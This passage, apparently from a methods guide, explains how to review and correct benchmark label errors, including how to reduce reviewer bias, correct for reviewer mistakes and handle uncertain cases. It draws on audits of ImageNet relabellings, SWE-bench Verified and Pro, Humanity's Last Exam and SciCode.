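A reviewer who knows that most labels in a batch are wrong needs less evidence to reject one. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely to occur if the label is right as if it is wrong. The label still has a 67% chance of being wrong in a batch where 80% of labels are wrong, but an 11% chance in a batch where 20% are. A reviewer who took the batch's error rate into account would therefore reject the label in the first batch and accept it in the second. That can be a sensible way to guess about a single case, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the ranking that the review was meant to check.

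Including cases where the AI output and the reference label agree makes it harder for reviewers to guess the makeup of the sample. In the earlier example of 500 reviews, including the 300 agreements lowers the share of wrong labels in the sample from 65% to 27%. The agreements require no extra reviews if the team already needs them to estimate accuracy. Reviewers should see all the cases in random order, without disagreement scores or file names that reveal which group a case belongs to.

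Reviewers can still recognize an agreement at the comparison stage, because the output and the label are the same. The team can add a decoy, such as the model's second choice, so that every case has two different answers. Decoys take time to prepare, and some will turn out to be acceptable, so the program has to keep track of them.

Cecil and Freedman took the opposite approach. Of the 834 sections they sent to adjudicators, 95% had drawn disagreement between annotators or between an annotator and GPT-5, which had checked the same text. The adjudicators also read comments describing the suspected errors. The medical experts reported an error in 85% of their judgements. Nobody judged the same sections without flags, so it is unclear how much the flags contributed to that rate. The study also did not vary the share of true errors in a batch. A team could measure both effects on its own reviewers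 by placing cases with known answers in batches with different shares of true errors, and by telling only some reviewers that the cases were flagged.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the answers

People tend to accept suggested answers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this by asking annotators to name the objects in photographs, usually with one class suggested but, for a small set, with no suggestion. A class got more votes when it was suggested in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and for kitchen objects in another set, but the effect was weak or absent in the street scenes of KITTI. Suggestions seem to influence annotators more when objects are ambiguous. A statistical correction removed at most about half of the bias, so preventing it is better than correcting it.

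*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task. It left open whether domain experts would resist those suggestions better.

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts judged each section on their own, then again after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. At first they saw an error in 65% of cases and none in 22%, and needed to do research in 12%. After reading the comments, they reported errors in nearly all of the "needs research" cases and in about a third of the cases where they had seen no error (8% of the total). Cecil and Freedman counted an error if the expert reported it at either step, so the comments could only raise the number. Some experts will have noticed a real mistake, while others may have been persuaded by a wrong comment. The study cannot separate the two, but because it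 recorded the first judgement, it shows how many verdicts depend on the comments.

People who judge cases independently still overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels the attributes of speakers in multilingual text, also showed annotators the model's output only after they had given their own answer. An expert then relabelled a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreement. For eight of the nine attributes, over 90% of the annotators' original marks matched the expert's labels, but the annotators had often found only about half of the cases where an attribute applied. They probably missed a smaller share in the full data, since choosing cases for disagreement favours those with omissions.

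Showing the answers afterwards gives reviewers a chance to catch such omissions. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, annotators took a second look at difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and they accepted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases. The project hides which model made a suggestion, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may still nudge annotators. Hiding the source is harder with free text, because a model's answer may be longer or more polished than the reference. Putting both into the same format helps, as long as the editing does not change their meaning.

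### Experts who labelled without seeing the models' answers

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of three ways to use two education experts' time. The experts first wrote instructions for labelling 29 kinds of teaching move in tutoring transcripts. Six language models applied an early version of the instructions to 6,595 utterances, and the researchers picked out cases where the models strongly disagreed.

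In one arrangement, each expert labelled 60 of these cases and gave a reason for every label. The experts did not see the models' predictions or the "target label", which was the teaching move the project had selected the case for. Cases for different target labels came in random order. A language model then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. In another arrangement, the experts edited instructions that a model had already rewritten. In a third, they answered a model's questions about the disputed cases.

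He and colleagues tested the resulting instructions by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances whose labels the experts had already agreed on.

| Instructions | Match with experts' labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | – |
| Experts edited a model's rewrite | 52.0% or 53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 179 minutes |
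| Experts labelled cases, with predictions hidden | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

*The ranges cover different ways of using the experts' input. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project.*

The blind labelling worked best, but the study does not show that hiding the predictions was the reason. The experts did a different task in each arrangement, spent three times as long on labelling as on editing, and always did the labelling last. They had also already finished the six-month project, so a newcomer might not do as well in three hours. Labelling a case and writing a reason took just under three minutes on average, which is useful for planning.

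### A list of proposals or a free choice

ReaL and ReImageNet show how much the method of review can matter, because both cover the same 50,000 images.

| | ReaL | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Five crowd workers per task | Seven trained annotators in total |
| Images reviewed | 24,889 | All 50,000 |
| Task | Say whether each proposed class is present | Draw a box around each object that stands out and name it |
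| Available answers | Up to eight classes at a time | All 1,000 classes |

For ReaL, six image classifiers proposed an average of 7.4 classes per image, which is far easier to judge than 1,000. But the raters could not choose a class that no model had proposed. When the right class is missing from the list, raters can still reject the old label but cannot supply the correct one. Beyer and colleagues report that the proposals included 97.1% of the correct classes in 256 images labelled by five experts. These experts also chose from a list, a longer one proposed by 19 models, so the figure leaves out any correct class that all 19 missed.

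Beyer and colleagues also kept the old label without review if all the models agreed with it, which they considered safe. This halved the work, but it also meant that raters could not find errors that the models shared with the label.

The ReImageNet annotators saw each image alongside boxes proposed by one model and 20 classes suggested by another. These suggestions were optional, and the annotators could choose any class. The suggestions helped them notice objects they might have overlooked.

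Guo compared the two sets of verdicts on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet has a settled answer.

| | ReaL: old label right | ReaL: old label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ReImageNet: old label right** | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| **ReImageNet: old label wrong** | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Chance alone would produce 77% agreement, because both accept most of the labels. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 31%, so correcting ImageNet with one would change a largely different set of labels than correcting it with the other.

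ReaL rejects more labels mainly because its raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images. But it also misses many errors. It rejects 56% of the labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, compared with 82% in a sample of images that eight classifiers had all misclassified. We would expect this gap if ReaL depends on models to identify doubtful labels. The proposed classes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the projects, which also used different reviewers and different rules about which objects count.

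This is a reason to ask reviewers of disagreements an open question before showing them a list. The open question lets them find an answer that differs from both the model's and the reference's, and the list helps them notice what they overlooked.

### Clinical judgement or published sources

A team also has to decide what counts as evidence. Cecil and Freedman had two groups judge the same 834 sections of medical text. Medical experts relied on their training and experience, while professional fact-checkers looked for published sources.

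| | Fact-checkers: error | Fact-checkers: no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical experts: error** | 66% | 18% |
| **Medical experts: no error** | 9% | 7% |

The groups agreed on 73% of the sections. Both found errors in most sections, so they would have agreed on about 67% even if their verdicts were unrelated. Reviewers from the same group also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they had both judged, compared with 80% expected by chance, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%, compared with 62%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the disagreement between the groups comes from the kind of evidence they used.

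The choice of reviewers still changes the score. GPT-5 found 80% of the errors when the reference was based on the fact-checkers' verdicts, but only 71% when it was based on the medical experts'. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the model's way of judging may be closer to checking published sources. Fact-checkers needed to do research for 35% of their judgements, compared with 12% for the medical experts. If a team can afford only one kind of reviewer, it should choose before seeing any scores and say which kind it used.

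### How many reviewers, and what to do when they split

A second reviewer catches some of the first one's mistakes, and a third can decide the cases where they disagree. Suppose each reviewer is right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers will disagree on 18% of cases. If a third decides those, the final verdict is right 97.2% of the time, the same as if three people voted on every case. For 500 cases, using the third reviewer only for disagreements takes about 1,090 reviews instead of 1,500.

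The remaining errors include the 1% of cases where the first two reviewers make the same mistake. The third reviewer never sees these cases, just as discrepant resolution leaves shared errors unexamined. Shared mistakes will be more common if the reviewers had the same training or consult the same sources. Sending a random sample of unanimous verdicts to the third reviewer shows how common these mistakes are.

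Large panels suit cheap labels better than expert labels. Beyer and colleagues combined five raters' answers using a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rates, and found that it worked better than a majority vote. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 answers per object, and 11 more for ambiguous ones. They kept the distribution of votes as the label, which preserves information that a majority vote would discard.

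Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists independently labelled 499 images of the eye and agreed on 329. For the other 170, they took turns explaining their reasoning in writing and revising their labels until all three agreed or they reached 15 turns per image, which allowed up to 2,550 further reviews. Discussion can bring out a detail that only one person noticed, but a confident colleague can also talk the others out of a correct answer. If the team keeps the independent labels, it can check how often discussion overturned the initial majority.

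The written reasons can also be used for training. In an experiment with ten less specialised eye-care professionals, some saw only which of their answers were wrong, while others also read the specialists' discussions. Those who read the discussions understood the correct diagnoses better, and their accuracy on new images improved significantly for one of four conditions.

Reviewers need an "unsure" option, but every unsure answer makes the estimate less precise. Beyer and colleagues told raters to answer "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. When Guo had a volunteer check 200 images from ImageNet-A, the volunteer marked 60 as unclear and found a wrong label in 10% of the rest. The error rate for all 200 would be 7% if the 60 unclear images were all labeled correctly and 37% if they were all labeled incorrectly.

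### Testing the reviewers with known answers

The team can check how often reviewers are wrong by including cases whose answers it already knows, but the reviewers must not be able to recognise these cases. Volkov and colleagues secretly gave the same images to several annotators to compare their work, but the annotators sometimes found out when they discussed difficult cases with each other.

Guo hid 30 known cases among the volunteer's images, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer accepted every correct label but missed four (29%) of the 14 wrong labels on which they reached a decision. Guo also showed the volunteer 20 images a second time, at least 50 items later. The volunteer reached a decision both times on 12 of them and never changed it. Repeats measure only consistency, so they could not reveal that the volunteer was missing wrong labels.

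The known cases allow a correction. Let *a* be the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *b* the share of wrong labels that the reviewer accepts. If the true share of wrong labels is *p*, the reviewer will report a share of *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (reported share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Among ImageNet-Hard images from sources other than ImageNet, the volunteer reported wrong labels in 41% of the cases they could decide. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.29, the corrected share is 57%. Guo's 95% interval for this share is 40% to 90%, which is wide largely because the miss rate is based on only 14 cases. Measuring a miss rate of this size with a standard error of five points would take about 80 known wrong labels. A team that wanted to correct each reviewer's results separately would need that many for each reviewer.

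Known cases also tend to be too easy. Guo chose images on which ReaL and ReImageNet agree, which leaves out images that earlier reviewers disagreed on. Reviewers may well have a higher miss rate on disputed cases than on known ones. Adding difficult cases that a specialist panel has settled makes the test more realistic, although the panel can also be wrong.

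## Interpreting verdicts when model, reference or reviewer may be wrong

A reviewer's rejection of a reference label does not establish that the model's output is right, because the label and the output can both be wrong, and reviewers sometimes reject correct labels. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In one OpenAI audit of a coding benchmark, the same verdicts give an error rate of 59% among the tasks reviewed, or 16% among all tasks.

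### Four questions for every case

Reviewers can take each disputed case through four questions, in this order:

1. Is the question well posed? If it leaves out a detail that matters, several answers may be correct, or none.
2. Is the reference label right?
3. Did the scoring rule misread the output, for instance because of its format?
4. Is the output right?

Reviewers start with the question because they can't judge an answer without knowing what was asked. They need to check the reference and the output separately, since both can be wrong. Checking the scoring rule before judging the output helps them avoid counting a scoring error as a model error.

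Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench and its successors offer clear examples. An AI agent receives a software project and a description of a problem, and changes the code to solve it. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests. These tests come from the human developers' original fix and serve as the reference label.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of one such benchmark. One task asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the name of its folder, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The instruction never mentioned dropping ".app", so the question was badly posed. In another task, the instruction specified one type of input and the test supplied a different one, which is an error in the reference. The grading program was also faulty. It could not install the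 hidden tests if an agent had edited one of the same files, so 44 runs failed regardless of the quality of their code.

Dan and colleagues checked whether a repaired instruction was complete by having an engineer who had never seen the original task solve it from the new text alone. A solution that passes the hidden tests shows that the text was enough for one competent reader, but the tests may still reject someone else's correct solution.

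Agreement among models is a reason to check the reference, but it does not prove the reference wrong, since models share mistakes. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, 107 of which all twelve missed. From those 107, the researchers selected for inspection the questions where at least eight models had chosen the same option.

| Verdict | What the team can conclude | What remains open |
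|---|---|---|
| Model right | This label is wrong | Whether similar labels are wrong, and whether the model reasoned soundly or remembered the answer |
| Reference right | This output is wrong | Whether the model lacks the skill or slipped once |
| Neither right | Both are wrong | The true answer, unless the reviewer supplied one |
| Both acceptable | The scoring rule should accept both | Whether it should accept further answers |
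| Undecidable | The reviewers could not settle the case | Whether more evidence would settle it |

A scoring fault has no row because the output and the label never really disagreed. The remedy is to fix the checker and rerun it on every output, since the same fault may have affected others.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, studied how wrong references affect the grading of right outputs. They used two language models to compare the description and tests of each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged a task if both models found that its tests required something the description left open. They then loosened the flagged tests and reran them on 2,186 code changes that had originally failed, and 61% passed.

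The 61% is an upper limit on the share of failed changes that were correct, because weaker tests also let through more wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those, the inspected changes fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) similarly distinguishes the share of tasks with faulty tests from the share of valid solutions that the tests reject. A task counts as faulty once, whether its tests reject one valid solution in a hundred or all of them.

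### Labelling errors and legitimate variation

Two careful people can label the same case differently without either making a mistake. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated this variation from error by having annotators reconsider their own labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of texts and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, each annotator judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them.

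A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (about 15%) were errors. The other 749 average 1.5 per pair of texts, so many pairs have more than one valid label.

The error rate depends on who judges. If a label instead needs a reason that at least two of the other three annotators accept, 236 labels (27%) fail. The two rules can also conflict on the same label. In one case, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to one text, and can cost as much as $5 according to the other. An annotator chose "false" because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". That annotator later rejected the reason, but two of the other three accepted it.

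Variation in valid labels also takes up places in ranked lists. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by GPT-4's scores for the reasons, 46 of the top 100 were errors. At least 43 of the others were valid labels for texts that had more than one valid label. A reviewer who can answer only "right" or "wrong" may well count many of these valid labels as errors.

Asking the original annotators to reconsider works only if they are available, and some will defend a bad reason or abandon a good one. Recent work on code relies on counterexamples instead. Aggarwal and Hu require their two models to describe a reasonable, correct solution that the tests would reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 training tasks, goes further and requires someone to write that solution and run it. If it passes, the suspicion is unproven. Similarly, in other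 tasks, a reviewer who rejects a label should be able to name the evidence or rule that it contradicts, and a reviewer who accepts two answers should be able to give, for each one, a reading of the question that supports it.

Even counterexamples leave some cases open, because people can disagree about whether the alternative solution is correct. In the training-task audit, at least one of two families of AI models concluded that the tests rejected correct solutions in 1,091 tasks, and both families agreed on 963 of these. The result is therefore best reported as a range, from 43% of the tasks if both families must agree to 48% if one is enough.

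The FDA suggests that laboratories evaluating medical tests with unclear results calculate their figures twice, counting all the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Leaving them out will probably bias the estimate. The same method can be used when reviewing disagreements between a model and reference labels. Suppose the two disagree on 800 of 10,000 cases, and experts check a random 200 of those 800. They find the model right in 100, the reference right in 60 and neither right in 20, and cannot decide the last 20. Counting the undecided cases first against the model and then in its favor gives an estimate that the model is right in 50% to 60% of the disagreements. Its estimated overall accuracy therefore varies by 0.8 percentage points. Dropping the undecided cases would give 56%, but that assumes the hardest cases would split like the rest, which is doubtful.

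Both extremes assume that a true answer exists and that the reviewers failed to find it. If the question has no single answer, neither extreme means much, and the team should exclude the case from the score and report how many cases it excluded. Sampling error adds uncertainty beyond this range.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The best scores later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

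The company ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
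| Other material flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

*Counts calculated from the published percentages.*

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. Another task came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. Its description covers only one, and models often fix that one and fail the tests for the other two.

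Altogether, the engineers found material flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of the 138 audited and 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, much like the hard cases in TACRED. The 16.4% is a lower bound for the full set, since this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were also flawed, the overall rate would be 20%.

A model can consistently solve a task even when the task's tests are flawed. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that those tasks were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from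 the software's release history. When a model passes a flawed test this way, the task counts as an agreement, so a review of only the failures will miss the flaw.

Aggarwal and Hu's two models judged all 500 tasks, and both flagged the same 117, or 23%. These included 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but also 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. Their criterion includes mild cases, such as a test that requires the exact wording of an error message, so the 23% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's count of material flaws. One model flagged another 87 tasks on its own, and counting those would raise the share to 41%.

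### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents explored the code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. They did this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined and judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the 731.

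The two reviews assigned the same kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little of what the description requires. For 9.4% of the benchmark, engineers named this fault most often, while the agent-assisted review assigned it to 4.1%. This 5.3-point difference accounts for most of the 6.7-point gap between the two totals.

Models can pass some "broken" tasks, because tests that check too little accept incomplete solutions. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if only 27.4% of the tasks are broken, leaving 72.6% sound, those models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The 30% estimate therefore does not cap honest scores at 70%.

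The estimate also treats all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, because both percentages divide the number of broken tasks found among the 286 tasks the filter flagged by the full 731.

| Broken among the 445 unflagged tasks | Total, using the agent-assisted count | Total, using the engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 34% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 46% |

An estimate of 30% is compatible with the agent-assisted count if about one unflagged task in 25 is broken, but it is too low if the engineers are right. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged tasks would have narrowed this down. Sixty reviews that found no broken tasks would have put the rate of broken tasks among all unflagged tasks below about 5%.

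Dan and colleagues checked all 731 tasks in the benchmark and repaired or discarded 480. Even if those included all 286 that OpenAI's filter had flagged, they repaired or discarded at least 194 of the other 445. However, their definition of a faulty task was much wider than OpenAI's. Faults in the grading program or its environment account for 247 of the 480, and another 21 had no confirmed defect. The remaining 212, or 29% of the benchmark, had faults in the instruction or the tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two lists may contain different tasks, and 22 of the 212 have instructions that give away part of the solution or the tests, which is not one of OpenAI's main categories of fault.

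Their work does show that filters can miss many faults. Two AI-assisted audits flagged 200 tasks, and the confirmed flags led engineers to add missing requirements to 25 instructions. A final pass over the whole set led to the same kind of fix in another 94. Filters also raise false alarms. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags were for instructions that supposedly gave the solution away.

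### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Engineers and experts make mistakes too, and a team that has measured their error rates can correct for those mistakes. The previous section used such a correction for one volunteer's verdicts on photographs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models that grade answers in place of people, and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

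The same formula works for any property of a case, such as "the model is right". If reviewers report the property in a share *h* of the cases that have it and a share *f* of those that do not, the true share is

*t* = (reported − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers of disagreements are right 90% of the time, whichever side is correct, and find the model right in 55% of cases. With *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the corrected share is 0.45/0.8, or 56%. The correction is small because the mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel, and they cancel exactly when the true share *t* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *h*), which is 50% here. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that.

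Verdicts from reviewers who favour one side need a larger correction. If reviewers side with the model in 95% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, the same 55% becomes 47% after correction. These reviewers are still right 87% of the time, so their overall accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the correction.

Reviewer mistakes distort the estimated error rate most when errors are rare. If 2% of agreements are shared errors, and reviewers catch 90% of them but wrongly overturn 3% of the sound cases, they will report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. There are 49 sound cases for every shared error, so even a 3% false-alarm rate produces more reports than the real errors do.

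| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 23% | 23% | 90% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |

*For reviewers who catch 90% of errors and wrongly overturn 3% of sound cases.*

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 9,200 agreements, these reviewers would turn 184 shared errors into an estimated 436, lowering the model's estimated accuracy from 94.6% to 92.0%. Correcting the share of the 800 disagreements in which the model is right from 55% to 56% would change that accuracy estimate by only 0.1 points.

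The formula recovers the true 2% from the reported 4.7% only if the team knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the team believes the rate is 2% when it is actually 3%, the corrected figure is 3.1%. If it believes the rate is 4%, the corrected figure is 0.9%. Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty gives the corrected 2% a standard error of about 1.8 points with 300 reviewed agreements and 300 known sound cases, compared with 0.8 points if the reviewers were perfect.

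Preventing false alarms is therefore better than correcting for them. If a second reviewer must confirm every overturned agreement, and the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the reported rate falls to 1.7%. This second check takes about 14 extra reviews for 300 agreements.

The correction also breaks down when reviewers do little better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, *h* − *f*. For reviewers who are right 55% of the time, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

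Error rates measured on one kind of case may not hold for another, so agreements and disagreements need separate error rates. Aggarwal and Hu's two models caught 89% of the known faulty tasks in their test set and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these rates leaves the flagged share of SWE-bench Verified at about 23%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models flagged 35% of the tasks, but they had caught only 78% of the known faulty ones from that benchmark, and there was no set of sound tasks for measuring false alarms. The corrected share of faulty tasks is 42% if the false-alarm rate is 4% there too, but 32% if it is 15%.

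### When no reviewer has the last word

Measuring reviewers' mistakes requires cases with known answers, and in some fields nobody can supply them. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, faced this problem with recordings of brain activity from emergency patients. One specialist had read each recording with the patient's medical information and the technician's notes, and others read it later without them. Omurtag and Fenton estimated the readers' error rates from how often two of them agreed, but they had to assume how accurate the fully informed reading was. The later readings had a specificity of 64% if the informed reading was perfect, and 81% if it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

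*Latent class models* go a step further and estimate the accuracy of every source at once, treating the true answer as an unobserved variable. The usual version has at least three sources, such as a model, a reference label and a reviewer, and assumes that they make their mistakes independently once the true answer is given. In the simplest case, each source errs equally often on true "yes" and true "no" cases. Two sources with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ then agree in a share *A* of cases, where

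2*A* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

The error rates of the model, the reference label and the reviewer can be calculated without knowing any true answers, because the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknowns. If the model agrees with the label and with the reviewer in 86% of cases each, and the label and the reviewer agree in 82%, the solution is an error rate of 5% for the model and 10% for each of the others.

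The weak point is the assumption that the three sources make errors independently. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* derives formulas for three tests without assuming equal error rates, but warns that they have no basis when the tests' errors are related. Three yes-or-no sources produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of true "yes" cases. Estimating them uses all the data and leaves none to test whether the errors are independent.

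Suppose that in 1,000 cases, half of them truly "yes", all three sources agree on 770. The reviewer alone dissents on 130, the model alone on 50 and the label alone on 50. Two explanations predict exactly these counts:

| | Independent errors | Model and label share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 5.3% | 10% |
| Label's error rate | 5.3% | 10% |
| Reviewer's error rate | 14.2% | 10% |
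| Model and label both wrong | 0.3% | 5% |

If the model has learned the annotators' mistakes, the second column may be correct. An analyst who assumes independence would then conclude that the reviewer is the worst of the three, because only the reviewer does not repeat the shared mistakes. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, since both explanations predict the same proportions however many cases there are.

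Some latent class models allow for related errors, but the analyst has to choose how the errors are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which different choices fitted the data well but produced different sensitivities and specificities. Bayesian versions add outside information, such as expert opinion or earlier studies, which helps only as far as it is right. In the example, the analyst could choose between the two columns using a reliable outside measurement of the reviewer's error rate, if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the others'.

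The FDA calls it "troublesome" that models can fit the data equally well but give very different answers, and recommends reporting results under a range of models and assumptions. An analyst who considered only the two explanations above would report error rates of 5% to 10% for the model and 10% to 14% for the reviewer.

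## Correcting the labels and re-scoring models

For each faulty case found in the review, the team has to decide whether to replace the label, accept several answers, repair the question or drop the case. These choices change a model's score by different amounts, and some can raise it even if the model's answers are no better than the old score suggested.

### Four ways to correct a case

A wrong answer key needs a new label, and an ambiguous question needs clearer wording or a list of acceptable answers. If the team can't make any of these fixes, it has to drop the question.

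*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made such corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. One question described a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it, and asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, and experts changed it to exactly 1. A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions. The experts corrected the masses and kept the question.

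Suppose a model matches 800 of 1,000 labels. Reviewers check the 200 disagreements and find 50 wrong labels. The model is right in 30 of these cases, and both the model and the label are wrong in the other 20. The second column of the table shows the score after each kind of correction. The last column shows the score if reviewers also check the 800 agreements and find ten where both are wrong.

| Correction | 50 disagreements corrected | Ten shared errors corrected too |
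|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Replace the label | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Keep the old label and also accept the true answer | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Repair the question and run the model again | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Drop the case | 84.2% | 84.0% |

*The fourth row assumes that the model answers nine in ten of the repaired questions correctly.*

Replacing the label turns the ten undeserved matches into errors, so the score falls from 83.0% to 82.0%. If the old label is still accepted, those matches still count as correct.

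Dropping the 50 cases gives 800/950, or 84.2%. This is equivalent to keeping all 1,000 cases and crediting the model with 84.2% of the 50, or about 42 correct answers, when the reviewers found only 30. Dropping the cases also hides the ten shared errors almost completely, because it removes them from both the matches and the total.

If a question's wording is corrected, the model must answer it again, because its old output responded to the original wording. The new score therefore also reflects random variation between runs.

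### Repairing questions

Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts independently propose repairs that changed as little as possible and preserved what each question was meant to test. Other experts then chose or combined the proposals. If several strong AI models all failed a question, the experts could check it again, but agreement among models did not count as proof that an answer was right. The project kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and published the other 689 as a separate "uncertain" set, with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

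The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole set. The other models gained 8 to 12 points on the whole set.

The ratio of the two gains implies that these questions make up about a quarter of the set. GPT-5.2 must then have scored about 40% on the rest, so it did better on the repaired questions than on the untouched ones. One possible reason is that the untouched questions probably include many of the uncertain ones, whose keys may be wrong. Adding a missing condition can also make a question easier, and the experts could draw on repairs proposed by AI models, which may have favoured the answers that models tend to give.

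*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a gain comes from better grading alone. SciCode tests whether models can write programs for research problems in fields such as physics and biology. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if the code for every step passes its tests. Domain experts audited all 65 test problems, whether or not models had solved them, and a second expert tried to refute each correction.

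The experts found 263 defects, of which 192 could cause a test to reject correct work. One test did not allow for floating-point rounding errors. Another accepted only one of two valid sign conventions, although the question did not specify which to use. The experts also tightened eight tests that were too lenient and dropped one problem that had no unique answer.

Hu and colleagues then regraded some models' original programs with the corrected tests, before comparing those programs with new ones written for the corrected questions.

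| Model | Original programs, original tests | Original programs, corrected tests | New programs, corrected questions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
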